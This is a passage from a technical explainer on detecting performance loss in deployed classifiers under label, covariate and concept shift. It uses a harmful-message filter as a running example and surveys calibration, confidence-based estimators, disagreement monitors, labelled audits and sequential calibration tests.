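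Their version of label shift lets prevalence change by different amounts in different groups of people, while the distribution of inputs stays the same within each combination of class and group. Each group's error rates then carry over, but the overall rates may not. Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful messages in an English forum and 70% in a Malay one, with a false positive rate of 5% in both. If the English forum supplies four fifths of the harmful messages, overall sensitivity is 90%. If abuse in the Malay forum then quadruples, so that harmful messages make up 16% of all traffic, half from each forum, overall sensitivity falls to 82.5% and accuracy to 93.0%. An operator who used the overall error rates from before the change would calculate an accuracy of 94.2%.

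Group differences also matter for fairness. If a classifier has equal error rates in two groups, they stay equal under this kind of shift, but equal flagged shares usually become unequal. If 10% of the messages in each group were harmful, the filter would flag 13.5% of each group's messages. If the harmful share in one group rose to 30%, the filter would flag 30.5% of that group's messages.

### Metrics that depend on prevalence

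Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sorted 22 metrics based on the confusion matrix by whether they change with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity (the recall of the negative class) stay fixed. Eleven of them do. The table gives some metrics of each kind for the message filter. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between true and predicted labels.

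| Metric | 2% harmful | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| F1 score | 41.4% | 76.6% | 92.3% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Harmless share of unflagged messages | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

AUC also stays the same, because it compares random positive cases with random negative ones, however common each is. The Brier score and most measures of calibration change. Baygin and colleagues stress that their classification covers only changes in the class mix, so a metric that is stable under label shift can still change under other shifts.

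When the label distribution shifts, comparing two models by their F1 scores at a fixed threshold can be misleading. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers on a diabetes dataset in which the disease was more common in the new population than in the original one. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, one model's F1 score was 0.089 higher than the baseline's. The advantage disappeared when the baseline used a threshold chosen on the original data.

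Precision varies most. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured how much on real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their program searches stock-index futures for the sudden price moves that follow economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates and compared its detections with the official calendar.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
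| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who validated the program on the meetings and the Fridays would expect a precision of about 95% on the other business days. Huang and colleagues calculated 17.7% from the error rates and the prevalence, which is close to the real figure, but they used the program's actual sensitivity on those days, about 66%, rather than the 90% it had for the meetings. With 90%, the formula still gives 23%, so prevalence explains most of the drop.

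The same effect occurs in medical imaging. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus. About 12% of images in the full test set showed cancer, and the winning system, which had an AUC of 0.92, had a precision of 32% at a threshold that caught 90% of them. When the organisers resampled the test set to one cancer image for every 100 others, precision fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one.

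### Calibration and the best threshold

Label shift also makes the scores wrong. It multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by the same factor for every message:

factor = [q(harmful) / q(harmless)] / [p(harmful) / p(harmless)]

If the harmful share rises from 10% to 50%, the factor is 9. If it falls to 2%, the factor is 0.18. Scores that were calibrated at 10% then correspond to these chances of harm:

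| Score | True chance at 2% | True chance at 10% | True chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 50% | 90% |
| 66.7% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 94.7% |

Label shift can change the best threshold, depending on the operator's aim. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter should flag a message when it is more likely to be harmful than not. The threshold is then 0.5 at the original prevalence, 0.10 when half of all messages are harmful, and 0.84 when only 2% are. An operator who wants to catch 90% of harmful messages can leave the threshold alone, because label shift doesn't change sensitivity. An operator whose moderators can review only a fixed number of messages must raise the threshold when abuse increases.

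Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy. They trained a neural network for each task and validated it on a test set in which all classes were equally common. They then resampled separate images to imitate deployment, making the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest.

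Calibration error generally grew with the mismatch in prevalence. Temperature scaling, the most popular form of recalibration, did not solve this because it divides every logit by the same number, whereas label shift adds a constant to each class's logit. When Godau and colleagues also fitted a constant for each class and weighted the classes by their expected prevalence, calibration error stayed close to zero, and the average cost of the models' decisions was 25% lower than without recalibration.

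Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to other prevalences, and neither did many of the validation results. Without recalibration, deployment and validation scores differed by as much as 0.18 for accuracy, 0.32 for the Matthews correlation coefficient and 0.46 for F1. Recalibration reduced the largest gap for F1 to 0.35 but raised it for accuracy to 0.41. These are absolute differences, so improvements in deployment count as well as declines. Balanced accuracy and AUC remained reliable.

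Few researchers were taking precautions. Of 53 studies that had used the same datasets since 2020, only one mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling, so the label-shift assumption held by design. They also gave their method the new prevalences, although it still worked when they introduced small errors into these. A follow-up from the same institute, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), instead estimated the prevalences from the data and reports that the estimates were accurate on the 30 tasks.

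*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a similar correction on records from a different hospital. Before correction, the model's average predicted probability for each of its 12 outputs was off by a mean of 25 percentage points. Its probabilities for a narrowed aortic valve, which 5.1% of patients had, were much less accurate than predicting 5.1% for everyone. Adding one constant per output, calculated from the published training prevalence, reduced the average error to 1.4 points without any local labels. Recalibrating on local labels worked better than these constants for conditions whose local prevalence was furthest from the training prevalence, as expected, since the constants were calculated without the local prevalence.

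Smaller shifts may need no correction. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested text classifiers that answered only when their confidence passed a threshold, set so that they answered 80% of cases. Across 200 test sets with moderately different class proportions, the same threshold gave nearly the same average error and share of cases answered.

A classifier can rank cases very well and still have a badly placed threshold. Kelly and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.98 for the Google mammography system in London, but at its original threshold the system would have called back more than twice as many women as the first human readers did.

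### A failure that leaves the flagged share unchanged

All these calculations rely on the old error rates. Suppose abusers adopt code words that the filter doesn't recognise, at the same time as a news event fills harmless messages with violent language. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 9.44%.

| Per 1,000 messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 50 |
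| Harmful and missed | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless and flagged | 45 | 85 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 855 | 815 |
| Flagged share | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 37.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 86.5% |

The filter now misses five times as many harmful messages, but no test on its predicted labels can detect this. The correction formula returns the right prevalence, 10%, but the accuracy formula for label shift then gives 94.5%, eight points too high.

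Monitoring scores would not necessarily help. In effect, 40 harmful messages in every 1,000 have swapped labels with 40 harmless ones. If the two groups have also swapped scores, the score distribution stays the same.

Knowing the share of harmful messages as well as the flagged share isn't enough to calculate accuracy, because accuracy depends on how much the two groups overlap:

accuracy = 1 − flagged share − harmful share + 2 × share both harmful and flagged

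With 13.5% of messages flagged and 10% harmful, the overlap can be anywhere from 0% to 10% of messages, so accuracy can range from 76.5% to 96.5%. To measure accuracy, an operator therefore has to compare each prediction with the true label for the same message. In this example, a review of 50 flagged messages would reveal the problem, since about 18 would be harmful instead of the usual 33.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that a stable distribution does not guarantee a correct model. It found much work on monitoring features and predictions, but only two sources on monitoring concept shift.

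In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept shift left every label-free metric exactly unchanged in every window, because the inputs stayed the same and a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

### What unlabelled data can determine

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered an operator who knows the reference distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution q(x) exactly. They proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, this operator can determine the classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow only one q(y|x).

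One direction of the proof is simple. If the operator knows how likely each input is to belong to each class, they can calculate how likely each prediction is to be wrong and average over the inputs.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions of q(y|x), A and B, both fit everything the operator knows. A classifier could predict "harmless" wherever A gives a higher chance of harm than B does, and "harmful" wherever A gives a lower one. Wherever A and B differ, this classifier is wrong more often under A. Its accuracy therefore depends on which version is true, and the operator can't tell which one is.

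Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of messages and the filter never flags it. If 80% of those messages are harmful, the phrase accounts for errors on 8% of all traffic. If 30% are harmful, it accounts for errors on 3%. Collecting more unlabelled messages would measure the 10% more precisely but would not help determine which error rate is correct.

The theorem concerns classifiers in general. A particular classifier may happen to have the same accuracy under every version that fits the data, for instance because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others.

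Label shift and covariate shift each determine q(y|x), so an operator who can justify either assumption can calculate accuracy. But the same data can fit both, as Garg and colleagues show with two bell curves. To apply their example to the filter, let a single number, x, measure how abusive a message sounds. In the reference data, harmless messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and harmful ones a normal distribution with mean 2.93, both with standard deviation 1. The filter flags messages with x above 1.645, which gives its usual sensitivity of 90% and false positive rate of 5%. Harmful messages make up 10% of the total:

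p(x) = 0.9 · N(0, 1) + 0.1 · N(2.93, 1)

After the shift, the operator observes

q(x) = 0.7 · N(0, 1) + 0.3 · N(2.93, 1)

Under label shift, the two curves still represent harmless and harmful messages, so 30% of messages are now harmful. Under covariate shift, messages with a given value of x are as likely to be harmful as before, but more messages have high values. A message with x = 2 used to have a 35% chance of being harmful. That chance stays at 35% under covariate shift but rises to 67% under label shift.

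Under label shift, the error is the average of the old error rates, weighted by the new proportions:

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 6.5%

Under covariate shift, it is the old chance of an error at each x, averaged over the new inputs:

∫ q(x) · p(error | x) dx = 8.4%

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Harmful share | 30% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96.2% |
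| False positive rate | 5% | 9.8% |
| Precision | 88.5% | 75.6% |
| Error rate | 6.5% | 8.4% |

Any method that gives the right error rate under one assumption must give the wrong one under the other. This includes methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but this claim is too strong because their proof contains a sign error. The filter's error rate would be the same under both assumptions if the classes were equally common in the reference data and the filter's threshold lay halfway between the two means.

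### Why better input monitoring does not remove the limit

The operator in this example knows q(x) exactly, so their input monitoring is already perfect. A larger sample, a better encoder or a more powerful test could only bring a real operator closer to that position. Label shift and covariate shift produce the same input distribution here, so no statistic computed from the inputs can distinguish them.

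Input monitoring can still rule out some explanations. If the distribution of new inputs is not a mixture of the old harmful and harmless distributions, the change is not a strict label shift. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because any new distribution of familiar inputs is compatible with it. When the earlier alarm went off at a flagged share of 30.5%, accuracy could have been 93.5% or 77.5%. Monitoring the inputs might have revealed new slang, but only labels could have shown whether the slang was harmful.

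*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes when unlabelled data are enough to choose a classifier for new conditions. In its example, the learner knows that one of two features, but not which, classifies both the old and the new data perfectly. If only one feature works on the old data, the learner chooses that one. If both do, unlabelled new data can still rule one out if that feature's new values are unlike any in the old data.

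The difficult case is when both features have familiar values but indicate different labels. Suppose every harmful message in a filter's reference data contained a threat and came from a new account. Later, old accounts start to send threats, while new accounts post messages without them. In each of these messages, one feature indicates harm and the other doesn't. A few labels can settle which messages are harmful, but unlabelled messages can't, however many there are.

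### Prediction sets for each class

Some classifiers return a set of plausible labels instead of a single label when they are unsure. The operator might require the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time within every class, so that good results on common classes can't hide failures on rare ones. The operator meets this requirement by using labelled data to set a separate threshold for each class. Returning every label would also meet it, but the set would be useless.

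Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for these sets in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Without assumptions about the shift, the same labelled reference data and unlabelled new inputs can fit two situations that require different thresholds. Any method that meets the requirement in both situations without new labels must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

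For example, suppose 8% of messages are ordinary abuse and another 20% contain a new code phrase, which may or may not be harmful. If the phrase is harmful, 28% of all messages are harmful. To cover 90% of them, the filter must include "harmful" in its sets for at least 86% of the messages with the phrase, even if it covers all the ordinary abuse. If the phrase is innocent, the same filter adds a needless label to at least 17% of all messages.

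The result doesn't apply when the operator can justify an assumption such as label shift or covariate shift. In Han and colleagues' controlled test of pure label shift, thresholds from the old data stayed close to their intended coverage in every class.

Results on real image data varied. When a classifier calibrated on clip art was applied to photographs, with one threshold for all classes, its sets of predicted labels contained the true label 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Giving each class its own threshold, set from the clip-art labels, raised the worst class to 86% but more than doubled the average set size. In another experiment, on recognising human actions with a different sensor, separate thresholds made almost no difference and the worst class stayed near 0%.

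Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels would solve the problem. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence that every class meets the target, their method needs at least 74 labelled examples per class to set useful thresholds for all of them. By the same formula, the two-class message filter would need 42 per class. Since a tenth of the traffic is harmful, moderators would have to label about 420 random messages to find 42 harmful ones.

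## Estimating performance directly

An operator who wants to know whether accuracy has fallen can try to estimate it directly instead of testing for a shift. Some methods do this without new labels, but the identifiability theorem still applies to them, so each needs an assumption in place of the missing labels. Other methods use a small number of new labels and can assume much less.

### Average confidence

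A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the label it chose. If the message filter has only its two scores, its confidence is 66.7% for every flagged message and 98.8% for every unflagged one. With calibrated scores, these are also the shares of correct predictions in the two groups, so the average confidence equals the accuracy:

0.135 × 0.667 + 0.865 × 0.988 = 0.945

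The calculation needs nothing but the scores of the new cases. Researchers had long used it as a simple baseline, and Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, supplied the theory. Let S be the confidence in a prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every s. Averaging both sides over all cases gives

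accuracy = P(C = 1) = E[S]

The average over n independent cases has a variance of at most 1/(4n), so it approaches the true accuracy as the window grows.

The number of correct predictions in a window follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing coins with different biases, which gives a confidence interval for the window's accuracy. For 500 messages with the usual flagged share, the interval is about 93% to 96%. It accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the scores.

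The scores have to be calibrated on the new data, which calibrating them on the reference data doesn't guarantee. If the flagged share rises to 30.5%, the average confidence falls to 89.0%. The true accuracy is 93.5% if prevalence has risen and 77.5% if the false positive rate has, so the estimate is wrong in both cases. An operator who can assume label shift can first correct the scores for the new prevalence, which raises the average confidence to 93.5%. In the silent failure, where the flagged share stayed at 13.5%, the estimate would remain at 94.5% although the true accuracy was 86.5%.

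Kivimäki and colleagues showed experimentally that even covariate shift can break calibration. They trained seven types of classifier on artificial data with two features and recalibrated the scores on another 25,000 cases. They then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% without changing the probability of each label given the features. They estimated accuracy from batches of 500 cases and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The table gives results for two of the classifiers when the label depended on a case's distance from a circle. Errors are in percentage points.

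| Hard cases | Boosted trees (LightGBM): accuracy | Average error of estimate | Logistic regression: accuracy | Average error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.2% | 0.9 | 80.1% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 89.8% | 1.0 | 65.8% | 13.6 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 1.0 | 59.4% | 19.8 |
| 60% | 86.9% | 1.1 | 51.8% | 26.8 |

For the boosted trees, the errors are close to the minimum that chance allows in batches of 500. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so it gave similar scores to cases with very different chances of a positive label. Those scores were right on average for the original mix of cases, but not after the mix changed.

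With recalibrated scores, the correlation between calibration error and estimation error was at least 0.98 across all classifiers and degrees of shift. Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the average calibration error. The method therefore reduces the problem of estimating accuracy to keeping scores calibrated.

All the data were artificial. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML, whose monitoring library uses a version of the method. The researchers recommend the method only where concept shift is unlikely, and they advise combining it with input monitoring because a model's confidence means little for inputs unlike any it has seen.

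### A threshold on confidence

Neural networks often lose their calibration when the data shift. In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence to address this problem. The operator chooses a threshold t so that the share of reference cases with confidence below t equals the reference error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new cases with confidence below t. For the filter, whose usual error rate is 5.5%, t would lie just above the least confident 5.5% of reference messages. If 9% of new messages fell below t, the estimated accuracy would be 91%.

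The threshold method replaces the calibration assumption with the assumption that the share of scores below the same threshold still equals the error rate. Garg and colleagues reported that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, mostly on images. Kivimäki and colleagues instead found it less accurate than average confidence when both used recalibrated scores. Its average error was 4.9 points, compared with 1.3 for average confidence, when the best boundary was a straight line, and 12.6 points, compared with 4.2, when it was a circle. The threshold method did especially badly with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which produces only a few distinct scores. The filter with two scores would have the same problem, because the share of messages below any threshold could only be 0%, 13.5% or 100%, and none of these matches an error rate of 5.5%.

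### When labels and a few features shift together

Real shifts often fit neither label shift nor covariate shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define a broader category, sparse joint shift. The class proportions and a few features may change together in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given those features and the class:

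q(other features | changed features, y) = p(other features | changed features, y)

With no changed features, this is ordinary label shift. It also includes covariate shifts that start in only a few features.

The earlier example in which abuse quadrupled in a Malay forum is a sparse joint shift, with the forum as the changed feature. An operator who used the overall error rates got an accuracy of 94.2% instead of 93.0%. Knowing that the forum mattered would have been enough to correct this, and the method of Chen and colleagues, called SEES, searches for the feature that matters. The version for categorical data works as follows:

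1. Take a candidate feature and give each combination of its value and the true class a weight.
2. Choose the weights so that the weighted reference data match the new data as closely as possible, comparing both features and predicted labels.
3. Repeat this for the other candidates and keep the one with the closest match.
4. Estimate the new accuracy as the weighted share of correct predictions in the reference data.

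For the two forums, the right weights are 4 for harmful Malay messages, 1 for harmful English ones and 0.93 for harmless messages in either language. These weights give an estimate of 93.0%.

The method needs labelled reference data and unlabelled new data. The features that did not change must still distinguish the classes, and the solution is no longer unique if more than half of the features may have changed. This method, again, does not detect pure concept shift.

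In one test, on predicting COVID-19 test results, Chen and colleagues raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones, without changing the share of older people. A monitor that checked features one at a time would have detected changes in most of them, but not in age. SEES identified age as the changed feature and estimated a change in accuracy of 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5. Black box shift estimation, which assumes label shift, gave 26.3 points, and a method that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6.

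They also tried natural shifts between US states and between years. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, of the estimated change in accuracy.

| Method | Employment, by state | Income, by state | Insurance, by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES, continuous version | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES, categorical version | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Assuming label shift | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
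| Assuming covariate shift | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Both versions did better than the simpler methods, with one narrow exception in the insurance data. Under pure label shift, SEES did slightly worse than the method designed for that case. Its errors usually grew as more features changed.

### Disagreement between models

Many different classifiers can fit the same reference data about equally well. If they begin to disagree on new cases, the reference data did not settle how to classify those cases, and the deployed classifier may be getting them wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base a monitor on this idea, called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It has three steps:

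1. **Train.** The developers give the network a last layer that produces a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single value. The deployed prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of held-out reference cases, without labels. For each case they sample logits from these distributions, convert them to probabilities and draw a label at random. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch in which the drawn label differs from the deployed prediction. They do this many times for the same batch and record the highest rate, then repeat the whole procedure with other batches.
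3. **Deploy.** The operator calculates the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new cases in exactly the same way. An alarm goes off if it is in the top 10% of the recorded rates, or another chosen share α.

The operator needs neither new labels nor the training data, which is useful when privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised two-class version that searches all classifiers of a given type with low error on the reference distribution. They call a shift "deteriorating" if at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the reference. For other shifts, the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most an amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. They also prove that the monitor detects deteriorating shifts, given enough new cases, if the highest disagreement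 rate among these classifiers is greater on the new data than on the reference. Otherwise, the chance of detection stays near the false alarm rate however many cases the operator collects. A more accurate deployed classifier makes this failure less likely.

These guarantees assume that the correct label for each input has not changed. If the correct labelling rule is also one of the classifiers in the search, every real loss of accuracy counts as deteriorating, but a shift can also count as deteriorating without any loss of accuracy. For example, if some candidate filters flag a new slang word and others don't, D3M can raise an alarm even if the deployed filter is right about every message that contains the word. Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma on when a deteriorating shift does reduce accuracy, but no real shift can meet its condition. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least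 twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement, so the disagreement rate can't rise by more than the distance itself.

The experiments used α = 10% and very small batches. The table shows how often four methods, given 50 new cases, detected shifts known to reduce accuracy.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals |
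|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the classifier's scores | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Detectron did better in two of the three tests, but it needs the training data and has to retrain a model during monitoring. The test on scores performed close to chance on the new photographs, although the classifier's accuracy had dropped. D3M's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points between training runs on the heart data.

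Nguyen and colleagues tested for false alarms on harmless shifts by training a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitoring it in half-year periods. The patients changed over time, but performance hardly fell, and D3M had a low false alarm rate compared with the other methods. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the drop.

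This resistance to harmless shifts depends on the settings. Step 2 includes a temperature that controls how random the drawn labels are, and a badly chosen value can make D3M raise an alarm for every batch, including unchanged ones. D3M can't detect pure concept shift, and it may miss new code words if all the sampled classifiers classify them as harmless.

### An audit with 200 labels

A random sample of true labels measures accuracy without any assumption about the type of shift. Suppose that after the silent failure, which lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 86.5%, moderators label 200 randomly chosen messages and find that the filter classified 173 correctly and 27 incorrectly. The 95% confidence interval is

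0.865 ± 1.96 × √(0.865 × 0.135 / 200) = 0.865 ± 0.047

or about 82% to 91%. This excludes 94.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. An audit of this size would reveal the failure about 94% of the time, compared with 36% for an audit of 50 messages.

Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether the loss exceeds a tolerance the operator chose in advance, so that trivial declines don't cause alarms. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the filter's accuracy is 90.5%, which is evidence of a loss of more than 4 points. The audit would raise an alarm with a tolerance of 3 points but not with a tolerance of 5, even though the true loss is 8. With the 5-point tolerance, the operator would need about 700 labels for an 80% chance of an alarm. The same calculation works for an absolute minimum, such as a required accuracy of 92%.

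The formula is valid only if every message had the same chance of being selected. A review of 200 flagged messages would measure precision instead of accuracy. User reports would contain mostly abuse the filter had missed. Labels from a single afternoon may reflect one spam campaign. Leaving out messages that are hard to judge would probably hide many of the filter's errors.

Random audits require many labels when the class of interest is rare. About 20 of the 200 messages would be harmful. If the filter caught 10 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 28% to 72%, which rules out the old 90% but is too wide to show how far sensitivity has fallen. Estimating a sensitivity near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 harmful messages, which means labeling about 960 random messages. If threats make up 0.2% of messages, a sample of 200 will contain none about two times in three,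 and moderators would have to label around 10,000 messages to find 20.

### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

A second model can label far more messages than people can, but its labels contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of true labels to estimate and remove the bias that these errors cause. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply it to monitoring. In its simplest form, the estimate is

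error rate = H(unlabelled cases) + [true error rate on labelled cases − H(labelled cases)]

where H is the deployed model's error rate as judged by the second model's labels. Suppose a language model labels the 200 audited messages and 10,000 others. By its labels, the filter is wrong on 9.5% of the 200 and on 10% of the 10,000. The moderators found a true error rate of 13.5% in the 200, so the language model's judgement was 4 points too low there. The corrected estimate is 10% + 4% = 14%.

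The estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, but a bad model can make it less precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both H terms by a factor η, chosen from past data. With η = 0, the method uses only the true labels. If the errors found with the second model's labels correlate at 0.7 with the true errors, and unlabelled cases are plentiful, the best η roughly halves the variance. The 200 labels then give the same precision as about 390 labels used alone.

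The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the reference error rate plus a tolerance. Like the bounds from betting tests, these bounds hold at every step simultaneously, so the operator can check continuously. The guarantee holds for any type of shift, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step are random samples from that step's data.

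In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. For an image classifier facing increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at step 800. A monitor using only unlabelled data raised no alarm during the test. For a small language model that began to receive harder questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor did so at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger second model as the labeller, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

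The reduction was therefore 30 to 40 labels out of several hundred. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. Averaging over all steps since deployment also delays the detection of late failures. If the filter worked normally for 1,000 steps and its error rate then rose by 8 points, the average would take another 333 steps to rise by 2 points, and allowing for uncertainty would add to the delay.

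The deployed model can also serve as its own second model. Counting errors doesn't work in this case, because the model's predictions always match its own labels, so Zhang and colleagues measured the squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

### Monitoring calibration

How well average confidence estimates accuracy depends on calibration, and true labels can show whether calibration has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which checks for such changes. For each prediction whose outcome is known, it calculates the probability integral transform U, the predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the model is calibrated, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

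With two classes, U needs added randomness. If a message has score s, U can be a random number between 0 and 1 − s when the message is harmless, and between 1 − s and 1 when it is harmful. A harmful message that the filter scored at 1.2% then gets a U above 0.988. About 1.2% of all U values should be that high, but in the silent failure about 5% would be.

PITMonitor ranks each new U among all earlier ones, which gives a p-value that is uniform if nothing has changed. It then bets on where the next p-value will fall, using a histogram of past p-values. Because the time of a change is unknown, it combines bets that start at every possible time, with weights that add up to 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α if the values of U are independent and identically distributed before the change.

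Farran tested PITMonitor on a neural network that predicts a number, using 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares PITMonitor at α = 5% with two older detectors, ADWIN and DDM, at their default settings. Delays are counted in cases.

| Detector | False alarms before the change | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that starts in part of the input range |
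|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was better on every measure here, but its false alarm guarantee does not cover a stream of unlimited length. PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened, with an average error of 1.2 cases for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones.

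The monitor raises an alarm for any change in calibration, including an improvement, but does not detect miscalibration present from the start. Changes after a long stable period are harder to detect because the histogram has adapted to the stable data. Label shift also alters calibration, so a rise in abuse could trigger an alarm even if the filter's sensitivity and false positive rate had not changed. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm if cases become harder and the model's confidence falls to match. Average confidence would reveal that decline, so the two methods complement each other.

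### The case for routine testing in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for medical AI. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. Overall averages can also hide a decline in one group of patients.

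They call a test "statistically valid" if it is reproducible and has stated assumptions and known error rates, which regulators also ask for. They test first for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance, and finally look for the patient groups affected. One of their tests compares the joint distribution of patient characteristics and whether each prediction was correct. It can detect errors that have moved from one group to another while overall accuracy stayed the same.

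If a hospital pays for labels only after a test on unlabelled data has found a change, a failure that the test misses will never lead to an audit. The hospital therefore has to run small random audits even when nothing seems to have changed.

Dolin and colleagues also consider alternatives. Updating a model continually requires frequent labels, and regulators can't easily assess a model that keeps changing. Sequential methods based on conformal prediction, the approach behind PITMonitor's p-values, assume that cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Dolin and colleagues object that patients from the same hospital or period are correlated. But their own tests assume independent cases within each period, which the same correlations can also violate.

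The practical objections are that labels can take too long to produce and arrive too late. If a specialist needs ten minutes per case, labelling 200 cases takes 33 hours, and separate audits of five patient groups take five times as long. If the outcome takes 90 days to observe and a model handles 500 cases a day, an 8-point loss of accuracy leads to 3,600 extra errors before the first 90-day outcomes are complete. Dolin and colleagues suggest using stand-in labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They acknowledge that these labels can be noisy and can become less reliable over time.

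Labeling errors can make a model seem to be getting worse when it isn't. Suppose reviewers judge 5% of messages wrongly, independently of the filter's own errors. A filter with a true accuracy of 94.5% will then appear to be 90.0% accurate. This does little harm if the reference labels contain the same share of mistakes, because the comparison is still fair. But if the reviewers' error rate rises to 10%, the measured accuracy falls to 85.6% although the filter hasn't changed. Having a second reviewer check some of the labels in every audit can reveal such a rise.
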